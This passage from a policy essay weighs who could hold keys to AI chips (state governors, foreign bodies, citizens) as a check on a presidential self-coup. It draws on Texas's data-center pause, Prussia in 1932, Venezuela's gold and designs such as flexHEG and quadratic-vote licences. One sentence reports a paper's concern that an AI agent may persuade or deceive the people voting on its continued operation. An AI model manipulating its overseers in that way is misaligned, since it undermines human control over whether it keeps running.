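States have a lot of influence over whether a data center gets electricity, though none is known to hold a cryptographic key to AI chips. Texas used this influence in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, telling them to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited the projects waiting to join. Developers had to disclose their power and water use, their financing, and who owned and controlled each project, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT complied the same day. It postponed its first group study of large power users and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

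The queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centers. The projects' requests totaled 474 gigawatts, roughly five times Texas's record peak demand. Many will never be built. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays.

Texas's pause on data center projects did not stop sites that were already running. It also exempted sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and sites that generate their own power, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. A pause like this can limit how much compute a president will have in a few years, but it would not reduce the compute available on the night of a self-coup. Still, Governor Abbott acted by letter, without waiting for the legislature, and the grid operator complied within a day.

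On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits. The state had more trouble carrying out this order. Campaign groups noticed that some construction permits for data centers were still going through, and the state's environmental regulator had to suspend them, shut down its automated filing system and return to paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November. The grid pause showed no public sign of ending as of 28 November.

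By then Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers could write stricter rules. She takes office in January, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. If the governor of Texas held a key, it would then pass from a Republican to a Democrat.

Other governments have used similar powers. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline linked in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

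A 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 6*, requires utilities to have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for cutting power to customers connected directly to high-voltage lines, including data centers that are already running. Utilities use it during "firm load shed", when a grid operator deliberately cuts customers off to keep the whole grid from collapsing. The rule covers customers who connected after 31 December 2025, except for certain critical industrial users and gas facilities, and the utility must install the equipment before they connect. A separate provision covers new sites above a size threshold, normally 75 megawatts, whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has used up almost all its other options, it can have the utility tell such a site to run its generators or reduce its load.

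A governor could not easily use these powers against a president. They are meant for electricity shortages, and the law gives the governor no part in triggering them, so ERCOT would have to treat a political crisis as a grid emergency. The disconnection rule does not cover clusters connected before 2026, and a site with backup generators could keep computing until its fuel ran out. Abbott's pause also kept the law from covering more sites, because the large new sites it applies to could not switch on.

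Hydro-Québec, the utility owned by the Canadian province of Quebec, sells power to cryptocurrency miners on condition that it can cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A state that wanted a crude off-switch for AI clusters could require its utilities to sell them power on similar terms. A 300-hour limit would allow less than two weeks of cuts a year.

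### How the federal government could overrule a state

In normal times, American states have a good legal claim to decide who connects to the grid. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* recounts that the Federal Power Act of 1935 gave federal regulators authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and left retail sales to the states. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six grid operators to justify their rules on large power users. According to the law firm White & Case, the commission expressly declined to claim any new authority over how such users connect. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* does not list ERCOT among the six operators.

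In wartime or in an emergency that the Energy Secretary declares, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary order almost any temporary change to how the grid runs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 39 events since 2000 that led to such orders, most of them storms and heat waves.

The Department of Energy's emergency power over the grid extends to Texas. On 24 January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, ERCOT asked for an emergency order, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued it that evening. The department's *Order No. 202-26-01* allowed ERCOT to make data centers run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting customers off. A day later, a second order let ERCOT run certain power plants regardless of limits in environmental permits or state law, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Secures New England and Texas Grids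 Amid Winter Storm Fern*.

If a governor told ERCOT to cut power to a large AI cluster during a self-coup, the Energy Secretary could call the cut-off an emergency and order ERCOT to reverse it. That would be a new use of section 202(c), since most past orders kept power plants running, but the law covers the delivery of electricity and allows for emergencies from "other causes". ERCOT's managers, who have recently followed federal orders under this section, would have to choose between the two orders within hours.

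A court might eventually side with the governor, but the ruling could come too late to matter to a president who had kept the cluster running in the meantime. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement, sixteen months after the Energy Department first ordered the plant to stay open. The court held that section 202(c) covers only "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular", and that plant retirements are a matter for state regulators.

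Congress could also take away a state's authority in advance. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on almost all state and local regulation of AI. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but supporters in Congress tried again that November. The proposal exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI, though LawAI warns that nobody knows exactly which laws courts would put in that category. S.B. 6 would have a good claim to the exemption because it applies to any customer above a certain size, but a state law requiring locks on AI chips would have almost no claim. No state can lawfully regulate the federal government's own computers, so only Congress could give a governor a key to them.

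### Prussia, July 1932

Germany in 1932 was also a federation, and its national leadership wanted to remove the elected government of the largest state, Prussia, which covered about two-thirds of the country. Prussia's premier was Otto Braun, a Social Democrat, and his interior minister, Carl Severing, was in charge of the police.

On 20 July 1932, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed the national chancellor, Franz von Papen, as commissioner for Prussia. The *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932) cited Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president take emergency measures without parliament's prior consent. One of Papen's reasons was that nobody could form a coalition in the Prussian parliament after the last election. A second decree the same day gave executive power in Prussia to the armed forces minister, Kurt von Schleicher,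 and restricted basic rights. Hindenburg did not close the national parliament with these decrees, so this was not a self-coup in the sense used here, but it shows that a president with broad emergency powers can take control of a state government in a single day.

Severing called the order unconstitutional and said he would give up his office only to force, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Martial Law Declared in Prussia* (1932). *July 1932*, part of an online chronology of the Weimar Republic, attributes the lack of an uprising to divisions in the labour movement and the army's determination to crush any revolt. Prussia went to court instead. On 25 July the judges refused to suspend the commissioner while they considered the case, because they did not want to prejudge their final decision.

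The judges ruled on 25 October, 97 days after the decree, that the president could temporarily take power away from the Prussian government and appoint a commissioner, but could not remove the government completely and for good. The commissioners went on working as before, according to *October 1932* in the same chronology. The ruling also left the deposed ministers the right to represent Prussia in the Council of the Reich, the national body in which the states sat. A press cable reproduced in Papers Past's *Prussian Dictatorship* predicted chaos, with three governments side by side. Papers Past's *Prussian Cabinet* records that Braun chaired a meeting of his old cabinet the next day, and that it decided it had a right and a duty to carry on within the limits of the judgment.

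That arrangement lasted about three months. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the next day Hindenburg transferred the commissioner's powers to Papen, the new vice-chancellor, in the *Ordinance of the President About the Commissioner for the State of Prussia* (1933). On 6 February Hindenburg gave the commissioner further Prussian powers in the *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zur Herstellung geordneter Regierungsverhältnisse in Preußen* (1933), claiming that Prussia's reaction to the court's ruling had caused confusion in government.

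If Prussia had held a key to something the national government needed, and the key had belonged to the premier's office, Chancellor Papen would have gained control of it on the first day and could have signed any permission he wanted. Braun was still free and holding meetings in Berlin three months later, so if the key had been his personally, he could have refused to renew a licence or signed an order to stop throughout that time. But holding the key would have put him in much more danger, because the government had not needed to arrest him when all it wanted was his office.

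Prussia's size also made it a convenient target. If states had votes over a lock in proportion to their population, or to the number of chips on their territory, a president could win a large share of the votes by taking over one or two states. Giving each state one vote would make Texas or Virginia a less tempting target, but it would give a state with no data centers as much say as one with hundreds.

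### Federations and unitary states

The national government took control of the other German states faster. On 31 March 1933 Hitler's government issued a single law that dissolved every sitting state parliament except Prussia's and refilled them according to that month's national election results. Eight months earlier, when its power was far more restrained, the national government had needed a special decree and a court case to deal with Prussia alone.

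Peru, Tunisia and South Korea are unitary states, where regional and town councils draw their powers from the national government. A president who already rules by decree, as Fujimori and Saied did, can try to replace every council in the country with one more decree. Giving keys to a hundred mayors in such a country distributes control less widely than the number suggests, because a president can cut off the authority of all of them at once. Cities and counties in a federation are in a similar position, except that the state government usually controls them. Loudoun County's board may have great influence over data centers, but Virginia could overrule it.

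A federation offers more protection only while the central government has to act against each state separately. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president install a commissioner by decree, as happened in Prussia. The American constitution has no equivalent, and a president cannot lawfully dismiss a governor. But a president can take command of a state's National Guard, the part-time military force that normally answers to the governor, and send in federal troops. An American governor would therefore probably keep the office legally but might lose control of the building. This is better for a lock than the situation in Prussia, because a key that followed the office would stay with the lawful governor.

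### Pressure that stops short of a takeover

Many governors would cooperate with the president without being forced from office. Some belong to the president's party and would sign willingly, at least at first. Others depend on federal money. Asterisk describes an administration trying to override state AI laws, partly by making infrastructure funds conditional on how states regulated AI. The same method would work on a keyholder. A governor facing a budget shortfall might renew a licence "just for this month" and then find it harder to refuse the next time.

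State governments can also be undemocratic. A governor who has bent the rules of state elections has little reason to defend national ones, and may see a self-coup as a chance to retaliate against opponents at home. Asterisk acknowledges a milder problem, that distributed authority can slow down good policies as well as bad ones and that not every state's experiment will be wise.

Abbott's letter on the Texas pause was about electricity bills, water and local nuisance, and voters supported him. Only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data-center construction in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, KSL reports. A governor with a key to AI compute could be tempted to use it to please such voters, or to threaten to use it in a dispute over who pays for power lines. Requiring several states to sign would make this harder. So would limiting the key to a defined event, such as the closure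 of Congress, although somebody would then have to certify that the event had happened.

### What a governor's key would need

Keeping a state's whole key on one device in the capitol would be risky, because federal agents can search a governor's office with a warrant and, in a self-coup, could do so without one. A state could instead use threshold signatures, as a legislature could. The governor, the attorney general, the chief justice and the leaders of the two main parties in the state legislature could each hold a share of the key, and any three of them could sign for the state. The chips would still need only one public key per state.

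This arrangement also helps when a new governor takes office. The other holders can issue fresh shares without help from the defeated governor, whose old share is useless by itself. In Texas, Hinojosa would not have to rely on Abbott's goodwill in January. But in a state where one party controls every office, the five holders may act as one.

The shares should sit in different cities, guarded by state police rather than federal contractors. States could also store backups for one another, so that federal agents would have to act in two states at once to seize both a share and its backup. The holders should use devices from more than one manufacturer, because the federal government could compel a single company to weaken its devices. As with legislators' keys, the chips should not depend on a government server to check the signature.

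It also matters which chips a state's key controls. If Texas's key counted only for data centers in Texas, a president could move the most important work to clusters in friendlier states. A key that counted toward a quorum for every large cluster in the country would avoid this, but Texas would then have a say over machines in Ohio. Most states would probably accept that only if they had the same say over machines in Texas.

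The last requirement is a rule for what happens to the key if the federal government takes over a state. There are three obvious possibilities, and their effects depend on the type of lock.

| After a federal takeover, the state's key... | Renewal lock | Revocation lock |
|---|---|---|
| passes to the federal appointee | The president gains a signature | The appointee never signs a stop order |
| lapses | The president gains nothing | The state can no longer help stop the chips |
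| stays with the elected officials | They can refuse to sign, unless someone forces them | They can still sign a stop order, if they are free |

If a president takes over a state government, it is better under either kind of lock for the state's elected officials to keep the key until the state holds a new election under its own laws. Letting the key lapse is acceptable under a renewal lock, provided that the quorum does not shrink when a state drops out, but under a revocation lock it would reward the president for every takeover.

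In 1932 a German court let President Hindenburg's commissioner run Prussia's administration but left the elected ministers the right to represent Prussia in the national council. This is a precedent for separating a state's key from its other powers. Because the key exists to check the national government, it belongs with the power to represent the state, and a commissioner who took over the schools and the police would have no claim to it. But 104 days after the ruling, Hindenburg needed only a decree to expand his commissioner's powers. A rule about keys would be safer built into the chip, with each state's public key fixed in the circuitry as Petrie proposes, so that no decree could transfer it.

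A fixed key would also protect a state government that deserved to lose it, such as one that had cancelled its own elections. Sometimes a federal takeover is the right response. In that case, the other states could have the power to suspend the key temporarily, by a large majority and with signatures that the chips can check. The president should have no vote on the suspension, and no one else should receive the key.

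## Foreign governments and international bodies as keyholders

A keyholder in Ottawa or Geneva lives beyond the reach of the president's soldiers, unlike a governor who refuses to sign. The president cannot arrest a foreign official without help from another country's police or appoint a friendlier successor, and a decree dissolving elected bodies at home has no force in a foreign ministry. Legislators and governors who defy a self-coup put their homes and families at risk, whereas a foreign official usually risks a diplomatic quarrel. Foreign holders could also keep talking to one another, which was hard for members of Peru's Congress during the self-coup of April 1992.

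Foreign keyholders might choose not to oppose a self-coup. They answer to their own voters or member governments, and may care more about a trade deal or a military base than about another country's constitution.

### States as approvers

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a more ambitious kind of security hardware than Petrie's off-switch, described earlier. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world. This processor could prove facts about a computation to outsiders without revealing the details, and could refuse to run computations that break a set of rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secret keys and perhaps blow thousands of tiny fuses to ruin the chip. The chip's owner, a quorum of states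 or somebody in between could set the rules. The paper lists several technical problems that engineers still have to solve.

In *Part III* of the same series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how states could share control. Every guarantee processor would contain, from the day of assembly, the public keys of a small number of "approvers", each a major state or a bloc of states. Chips would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because a rule would then need real international agreement about a risk, so no state could use the system to pursue its own political goals. The drawbacks are that decisions are slower and the approver least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules are. Majority voting would be quicker, but Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise combine to outvote it.

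This arrangement would make it hard for a president to remove the other keyholders' control. A president who forced the manufacturer to sign new firmware would still need the other approvers' signatures. A president might order a domestic chip designer to reveal a hidden weakness, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. Replacing the chips would also be slow, because no single state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips.

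However, flexHEG is meant for rivalry between states, and it treats each state as a single actor. Three things change if the danger is a state's own executive.

The executive branch would probably hold the American government's key, so the president would control it from the first hour of a self-coup. Rules already in the chips would stay, but nobody could add a rule against the president, because the president could veto it.

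Chips can enforce only rules about things they can detect. A chip can count the operations in a training run, but it cannot detect whether Congress is allowed to meet. Aarne and Petrie accept that whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the result, which the chip cannot detect either. Stopping a self-coup would therefore take a human decision, such as refusing an operating licence. To prevent governments from abusing such licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. That would protect a company or a small country from a hostile government, but it would not stop a self-coup, because the president's own government would sign.

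The third is the incentive to keep the agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state gets a value of 1 from the agreement, a larger value U from winning an unrestrained AI race, and nothing from losing the race or from a catastrophe. Breaking the agreement pays only if

U × (1 − p) × q > 1,

where p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, q has to be above 74%, and Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep it lower. But a president who respects the constitution may lose office at the next election, so the status quo is worth less to a president than to the country. If winning were worth three times as much as the status quo, q would have to be above only 37%.

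### A weekly signature from international bodies

In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) would let international bodies shut down industrial AI hardware, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous. He would adopt this control only if legal liability for harm proved too weak. A trusted chip would keep the hardware running only if it received "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies". At least one of the three must have no military affiliation, but Buterin does not name any of them. Consumer hardware would be exempt. According to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026), Buterin disagreed with Senator Bernie Sanders in March 2026 and still preferred this kind of control to a halt on AI data centers.

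Buterin's scheme is a renewal lock that needs approval from all three bodies. A president would have to win over every one of them, since a single refusal would stop the chips within a week. That is too slow for a self-coup attempt that lasts one night, like the one in Seoul, but fast enough for a longer one.

The same signature would work on every machine, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. Buterin wants this because governments tend to exempt their armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. But a body that wanted to stop one president would have to shut down large AI clusters worldwide, including those in countries that were trying to help stop him. It is hard to imagine any international body doing this over a constitutional crisis in a country the size of Peru or Tunisia.

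The bodies could instead issue a separate signature for each country every week. This would require a way to tell which country each chip was in. Petrie and colleagues think hardware could check its rough location by its distance from trusted servers, or the manufacturer could set the country when it made the chip. Separate signatures would make the lock usable against a self-coup, but they would also let two or three powers switch off a rival's machines while keeping their own running, whereas Buterin wants any limit to apply to everyone equally.

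### Myanmar's dollars in New York

No foreign body is known to hold a key to AI chips. Central banks offer a partial comparison, because they often keep gold and dollars abroad, and after a coup the foreign bank has to decide whose instructions to follow. That bank holds the money in its own vault or on its own books, while a president's chips would mostly be in the president's country. The comparison fits best with a renewal lock, where the president has the chips but needs something only a person abroad can supply.

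Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. This was not a self-coup, but the generals treated the central bank much as a president staging one might, installing a new governor and detaining the reformist deputy governor, Bo Bo Nge. On 4 February someone tried, in the central bank's name, to move about $1 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to *US blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty US$1 bil Fed account* (2021), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, the New York Fed's safeguards blocked the transfer automatically. American officials then delayed approving it until President Biden issued an executive order on 11 February that let them hold the money indefinitely. The order listed the central bank as part of Myanmar's government, which a trade expert called "a very deliberate addition" in Radio Free Asia's *Denying Junta Access to Myanmar's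 Foreign Reserves Seen as Key Anti-Coup Goal*.

The generals had captured the office that controlled the account, but that did not help them. The New York Fed has staff whose job is to ask who is behind an instruction, and its compliance manual provides for its lawyers to consult the State Department about events that may affect who controls a foreign central bank's account. A chip could not have made that judgment, because it would have accepted any valid signature from the central bank's key.

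The Fed was also lucky. One of the Reuters sources said the safeguards caught the transfer because Myanmar had been put on an international money-laundering watch list the year before. Without that listing, the money might have left a week before officials had clear legal power to stop it. Foreign keyholders would need that power in advance, since a cautious official without it may well sign as usual.

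### Venezuela's gold in London

The dispute over Venezuela's gold has lasted much longer. Nicolás Maduro's government gradually took power from the legislature. In 2016 Venezuela's highest court declared all decisions of the opposition-led National Assembly void, and in 2017 Maduro set up a rival assembly. After he claimed victory in a 2018 election that Britain considered deeply flawed, the National Assembly's president, Juan Guaidó, declared himself interim president. Britain recognised him on 4 February 2019. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed a board for the central bank, and each board sent instructions to London about the gold.

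The UK Supreme Court's judgment, *Maduro Board of the Central Bank of Venezuela v Guaidó Board* (2021), valued the gold in the Bank of England at about $1.95 billion. Court-appointed receivers held another $120 million from a gold deal with Deutsche Bank. The Maduro board sued the Bank of England in May 2020, and the Bank asked the court whose orders it should follow. The trial judge sided with Guaidó's board seven weeks after the suit began. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in October 2020 because Britain might have recognised Guaidó as the rightful president while still treating Maduro as president in practice.

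In December 2021 the Supreme Court applied the "one voice" principle, under which English judges must accept the British government's statement about who is a foreign head of state. Since Britain had recognised Guaidó, Maduro's control of the country did not matter in court. The judges also refused to examine whether Guaidó's appointments were valid under Venezuelan law, because English courts do not normally question the official acts of a recognised foreign head of state. Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that Maduro's side could still argue that Venezuelan courts had struck down the appointments, and that a lower English court would have to decide whether to respect those rulings. In 2023 the English courts held that they would not recognise foreign judgments that conflicted with the British government's stated view, according to Deka Chambers'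 *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023).

A leader could not use rulings from friendly domestic judges to get assets out of a foreign vault. A key held abroad would be protected in the same way if a domestic court declared the keyholder's authority void.

But keeping the gold from Maduro did not remove him from power. He stayed until American special forces captured him in January 2026, after Guaidó's interim government had ended. The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Britain would not recognise the new leadership under Maduro's former deputy, Delcy Rodríguez. City AM's *Bank of England Venezuelan gold in focus after Maduro capture* valued the gold at $4.8 billion by then and reported that Washington was open to working with Rodríguez.

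Britain's position has since softened. In September the two countries announced that they would exchange ambassadors. Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition had agreed in August to recover the gold for the victims of the June earthquakes, and on 28 October she ordered officials to start the process, saying there were no more excuses, according to Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sube el tono y exige al Banco de Inglaterra devolver* (2026). On 27 November her party announced that a British official would soon visit Caracas to discuss releasing about 31 tonnes. Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los próximos días* (2026) adds that six Venezuelan negotiators, three from each side, would then travel to London. By then the Bank of England had withheld the gold for about seven years.

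### Deciding who the lawful government is

A foreign keyholder has to decide whom to obey, and international practice offers little guidance in a self-coup. Britain announced in 1980 that it would stop formally recognising governments. After an unconstitutional change of regime, it would decide how to deal with the new rulers based on whether they controlled the country and seemed likely to keep control. Its recognition of Guaidó was an explicit exception. A president who carries out a successful self-coup passes the test of control immediately, because the president already controlled the army, the ministries and the capital.

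There may also be no rival to recognise. In Venezuela two men claimed the presidency, so a judge could ask the Foreign Office which one Britain accepted. After Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament, everyone still agreed that he was president, and the dispute was over what a president may do. Ambassadors normally stay at their posts in such cases, and Britain kept one in Caracas even after it stopped recognising Maduro as president.

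Agreements about foreign keys could therefore depend on whether the legislature has been free to meet during the past two weeks, or whether the courts are open. They should not require keyholders to decide who the government is. Foreign embassies can usually check whether these institutions are open by sending someone to look. This test would still miss gradual erosion of democracy, since a legislature full of loyalists can meet freely.

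A foreign holder can refuse a request simply because it doubts the person asking, as the New York Fed did in February 2021. Restarting the chips is harder, because the holder must first be satisfied that someone is entitled to control them. That can take years, and in the meantime the country's hospitals and companies, as well as the president, may be without computing power. Venezuela's earthquake victims are in a similar position with the country's gold held abroad.

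It also matters which part of a foreign state holds the key. English judges follow their government on questions of recognition, so the foreign secretary might in practice control a key held by an English court. Two foreign governments can also disagree, as Britain and the United States did about Rodríguez in January 2026. If chips had needed both governments' approval to keep running, Britain's refusal would have stopped them. If a shutdown had needed both, the United States could have prevented it.

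### What foreign pressure won in Peru

Peru in 1992 is a better test of foreign governments' resolve because it was a self-coup, so they had to respond to a president they had been dealing with the week before. The Organization of American States had agreed a year earlier that its members would meet within ten days of a sudden interruption of democratic government in any of them. Its foreign ministers met on 13 April, eight days after Fujimori closed Congress. They condemned his action and called for a return to democratic institutions. The United States suspended most of its aid to Peru, and badly needed international loans stalled.

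Fujimori partly gave way. At an OAS meeting in the Bahamas on 18 May, 43 days after the self-coup, he promised to hold elections for a new congress to write a constitution. Peruvians voted on 22 November, 231 days after he had closed the old congress. The lawmakers he had dismissed did not get their seats back, and the new constitution let him run for a second term.

If the OAS had held a key to chips that Fujimori depended on, its members could have refused to renew permission in the second week of April, when they were most united. His promise in the Bahamas would have made it hard to keep refusing, and the November election would have made it harder still, even though it left him stronger. Foreign governments wanted Peru to have a government they could accept as constitutional again, but they did not insist on restoring the Congress elected in 1990, as its members would have. Foreign pressure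 also played a part in Guatemala a year later, where the self-coup collapsed.

### Objections to foreign keys

The obvious objection is sovereignty, since few governments would let outsiders switch off their computers. Rodríguez has rallied her ministers around the claim that the gold belongs to Venezuelans, not the Bank of England. A president could make the same argument more effectively about chips in a data center fifty miles from the capital.

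Reciprocity is one reason a state might accept foreign keyholders. Under flexHEG, each major state gives up some control over its own chips and gains some over everyone else's. States already accept a weaker form of dependence when they keep reserves in New York or London, though they can normally withdraw these at will. A treaty would give the arrangement democratic approval beforehand. If a later president withdrew from the treaty during a self-coup, the keys in the chips would not change.

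Foreign self-interest is a more serious worry. Aarne and Petrie describe a version of flexHEG in which each bloc can disable much of the others' compute, which would let states that have fallen behind make the leaders slow down or share technology. They see this as a possible source of stability, but in a self-coup it would also let foreign governments trade their cooperation for concessions. A president who urgently needs a signature might offer a port, a trade concession or the withdrawal of troops from an ally's border. Keyholders from rival blocs would be harder to win over together. Buterin also raises the option of having chips require proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly edit. A foreign government could still trade its signature, but everyone would be able to see that it had signed.

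The problem is hardest in wartime. No army would rely on computers that stop unless a foreign government approves, and that government might be neutral or even allied with the enemy. Exempting military chips would leave the president with the computers most useful for a self-coup. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow certain workloads once the authorities had approved them, which might cover air defence. But a usurper could also exploit permissions that nobody can revoke, for example by using a model approved for tracking foreign agents to track opposition politicians.

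A better solution is to make foreign keys count without letting them decide. Suppose five domestic holders and two foreign ones share a lock, and any four of the seven form a quorum. The foreign holders cannot keep the chips running or stop them without domestic support. How much they help depends on which side they take:

| What the president must do | Foreign holders oppose the president | Foreign holders support the president |
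|---|---|---|
| Renewal lock: obtain signatures from domestic holders | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Revocation lock: silence domestic holders | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With five domestic holders and a quorum of three, a president staging a self-coup needs three domestic signatures. Adding two foreign holders and raising the quorum to four changes that to four if the foreign holders oppose the coup and two if they support it. In a real war, a lawful government that had lost the foreign signatures could keep its chips running with four of its five domestic holders, a high bar, but one that a country under attack might meet. In a fake war, the foreign holders may be the most useful ones, since they are less likely than frightened legislators to believe a president who has provoked a neighbour by sending drones over its border.

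The table also shows the danger from governments that welcome the self-coup. Some will prefer a strongman who keeps the oil flowing, and an autocrat may welcome another autocrat. The country that designs the lock can choose its foreign holders while it is still a democracy, but their governments may have changed ten years later. It could pick institutions that change more slowly than cabinets, such as a foreign parliament acting by a two-thirds vote, or give the two keys to countries that rarely agree. It could also let foreign holders sign stop orders but never renewals, so that a government friendly to the president could help only by withholding its signature. A revocation lock would still need four signatures, so if both foreign holders withheld theirs, the president would have to silence only two people at home.

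## Citizens as keyholders

Foreign keyholders are safe from the president's police, but unlike citizens, they do not have to live with the outcome. A president can also seize the buildings of parliaments and governors, freeze their budgets and rewrite their legal charters. Several thousand private citizens, each with a small signing device at home, have no shared building, budget or charter. They also have no presiding officer to put under house arrest, and a decree abolishing the group would not change what the chips check.

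A large group of keyholders is also harder to coerce. Yoon's planners wanted the police to find 15 people. If 10,000 citizens held keys and the quorum was a bare majority, a president would have to obtain 5,001 signatures under a renewal lock, or silence 5,000 people under a revocation lock.

In practice, fewer people would probably be enough. Threshold signatures become cumbersome with thousands of participants, so engineers might divide the citizens into groups that each produce one signature. With 100 groups of 100 and majority rule at both levels, 51 people in each of 51 groups could act for everyone. That is 2,601 people, about half as many as before, and a president who knew the groups could concentrate on the friendliest.

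### Volunteers, lotteries and delegates

Citizens could volunteer as keyholders and publish their names, and a panel could pick those with the right skills and no ties to the government. They would understand the job and have chosen it knowing the risks. But the police would have a list of them, and whoever controlled the panel could fill the list with friends over the years.

A lottery could instead pick holders from the population register, much as courts pick jurors. No president could pack such a group gradually. To let outsiders check the draw, the organisers could publish a digital fingerprint of the register, wait for a random number that nobody could predict, and use that number to select the names. Auditors with a copy of the register could then repeat the draw. But the government usually keeps the register, and could add invented people to it beforehand. Many real people would decline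 the job, forget about it or lose the device.

Groups that depend on the chips, such as hospitals, universities, trade unions and newspapers, could also elect delegates. Delegates could call on lawyers, staff and colleagues in an emergency. But their organisations would have offices, bank accounts and official registrations, so a president could close them by decree, and the delegates would lose much of the advantage that private citizens have over legislators. Someone would also have to decide which groups deserved a delegate.

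### Citizens who vote and people who sign

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way for the people whom an AI agent affects to decide, one period at a time, whether it may keep running. Each person has a stock of a special currency and can spend it for or against the agent. The strength of each side is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²,

where each c is one person's contribution. Because of the square roots, many small contributions count for more than one large one. Five supporters who spend 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single opponent who spends 36 units has a strength of 36, and loses despite having spent more than all five supporters together.

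If support is high enough, and far enough ahead of opposition, the agent gets a signed licence with a compute budget and an expiry date. The device stops when the budget runs out or the licence expires, so this is a renewal lock. A safety ceiling limits the compute however popular the agent is. Starting an agent takes a bigger lead than continuing one, which would be useful after a self-coup because a president who had lost the public's permission would need more support to regain it than they would have needed to keep it.

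But in this scheme, someone else turns the citizens' decision into a signature, and the paper states that whoever holds the signing key "is the governance authority". It treats custody of that key as a central trust assumption and suggests giving the key to a quorum of stakeholder representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent. A president could therefore ignore thousands of voters and go after the signers. If seven representatives held the key with a quorum of four, the president would need only four of them. Citizens would have more control if the chips checked for signatures that only citizens could produce.

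Chandra and his co-authors think the scheme suits agents with a well-defined group of stakeholders and reversible effects, such as one that allocates a town's electricity. They rule it out for military uses and cases of catastrophic harm, and they do not offer it as a defence against a self-coup. The scheme also assumes that each participant is a real and distinct person, which is hard to guarantee when the executive issues the identity cards.

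The square roots create a further problem if a president can recruit helpers. Suppose one backer has 36 units, which give a strength of 36 if the backer spends them alone. Split among nine people who each spend 4, the same units would give a strength of (9 × 2)² = 324. The paper leaves protection against such collusion to other systems. It also identifies a problem it cannot solve, that the AI agent may persuade or deceive the people who vote on it. In a self-coup, the president could do the same and could use state television to do it.

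### The internet's root key

Private individuals already help to guard at least one important key. The domain name system translates internet names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures that let computers check the answers. Those checks lead back to one key for the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, looks after this key through an affiliate that runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

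IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 outsiders with active roles and 12 backups. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites, in Virginia and California. The other seven hold shares of a recovery key. The 21 come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and China, and only three are American. IANA picks them from people who apply, publishes their names and countries, and bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. Four have served since 2010.

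Normal use of the DNSSEC root key requires three of a site's seven officers, and recovering certain master material requires five of the seven recovery holders, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. Four times a year, officers travel to one of the sites for a ceremony that usually produces three months of signatures and that anyone can watch online. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a serving representative describes checking seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags while others follow the script.

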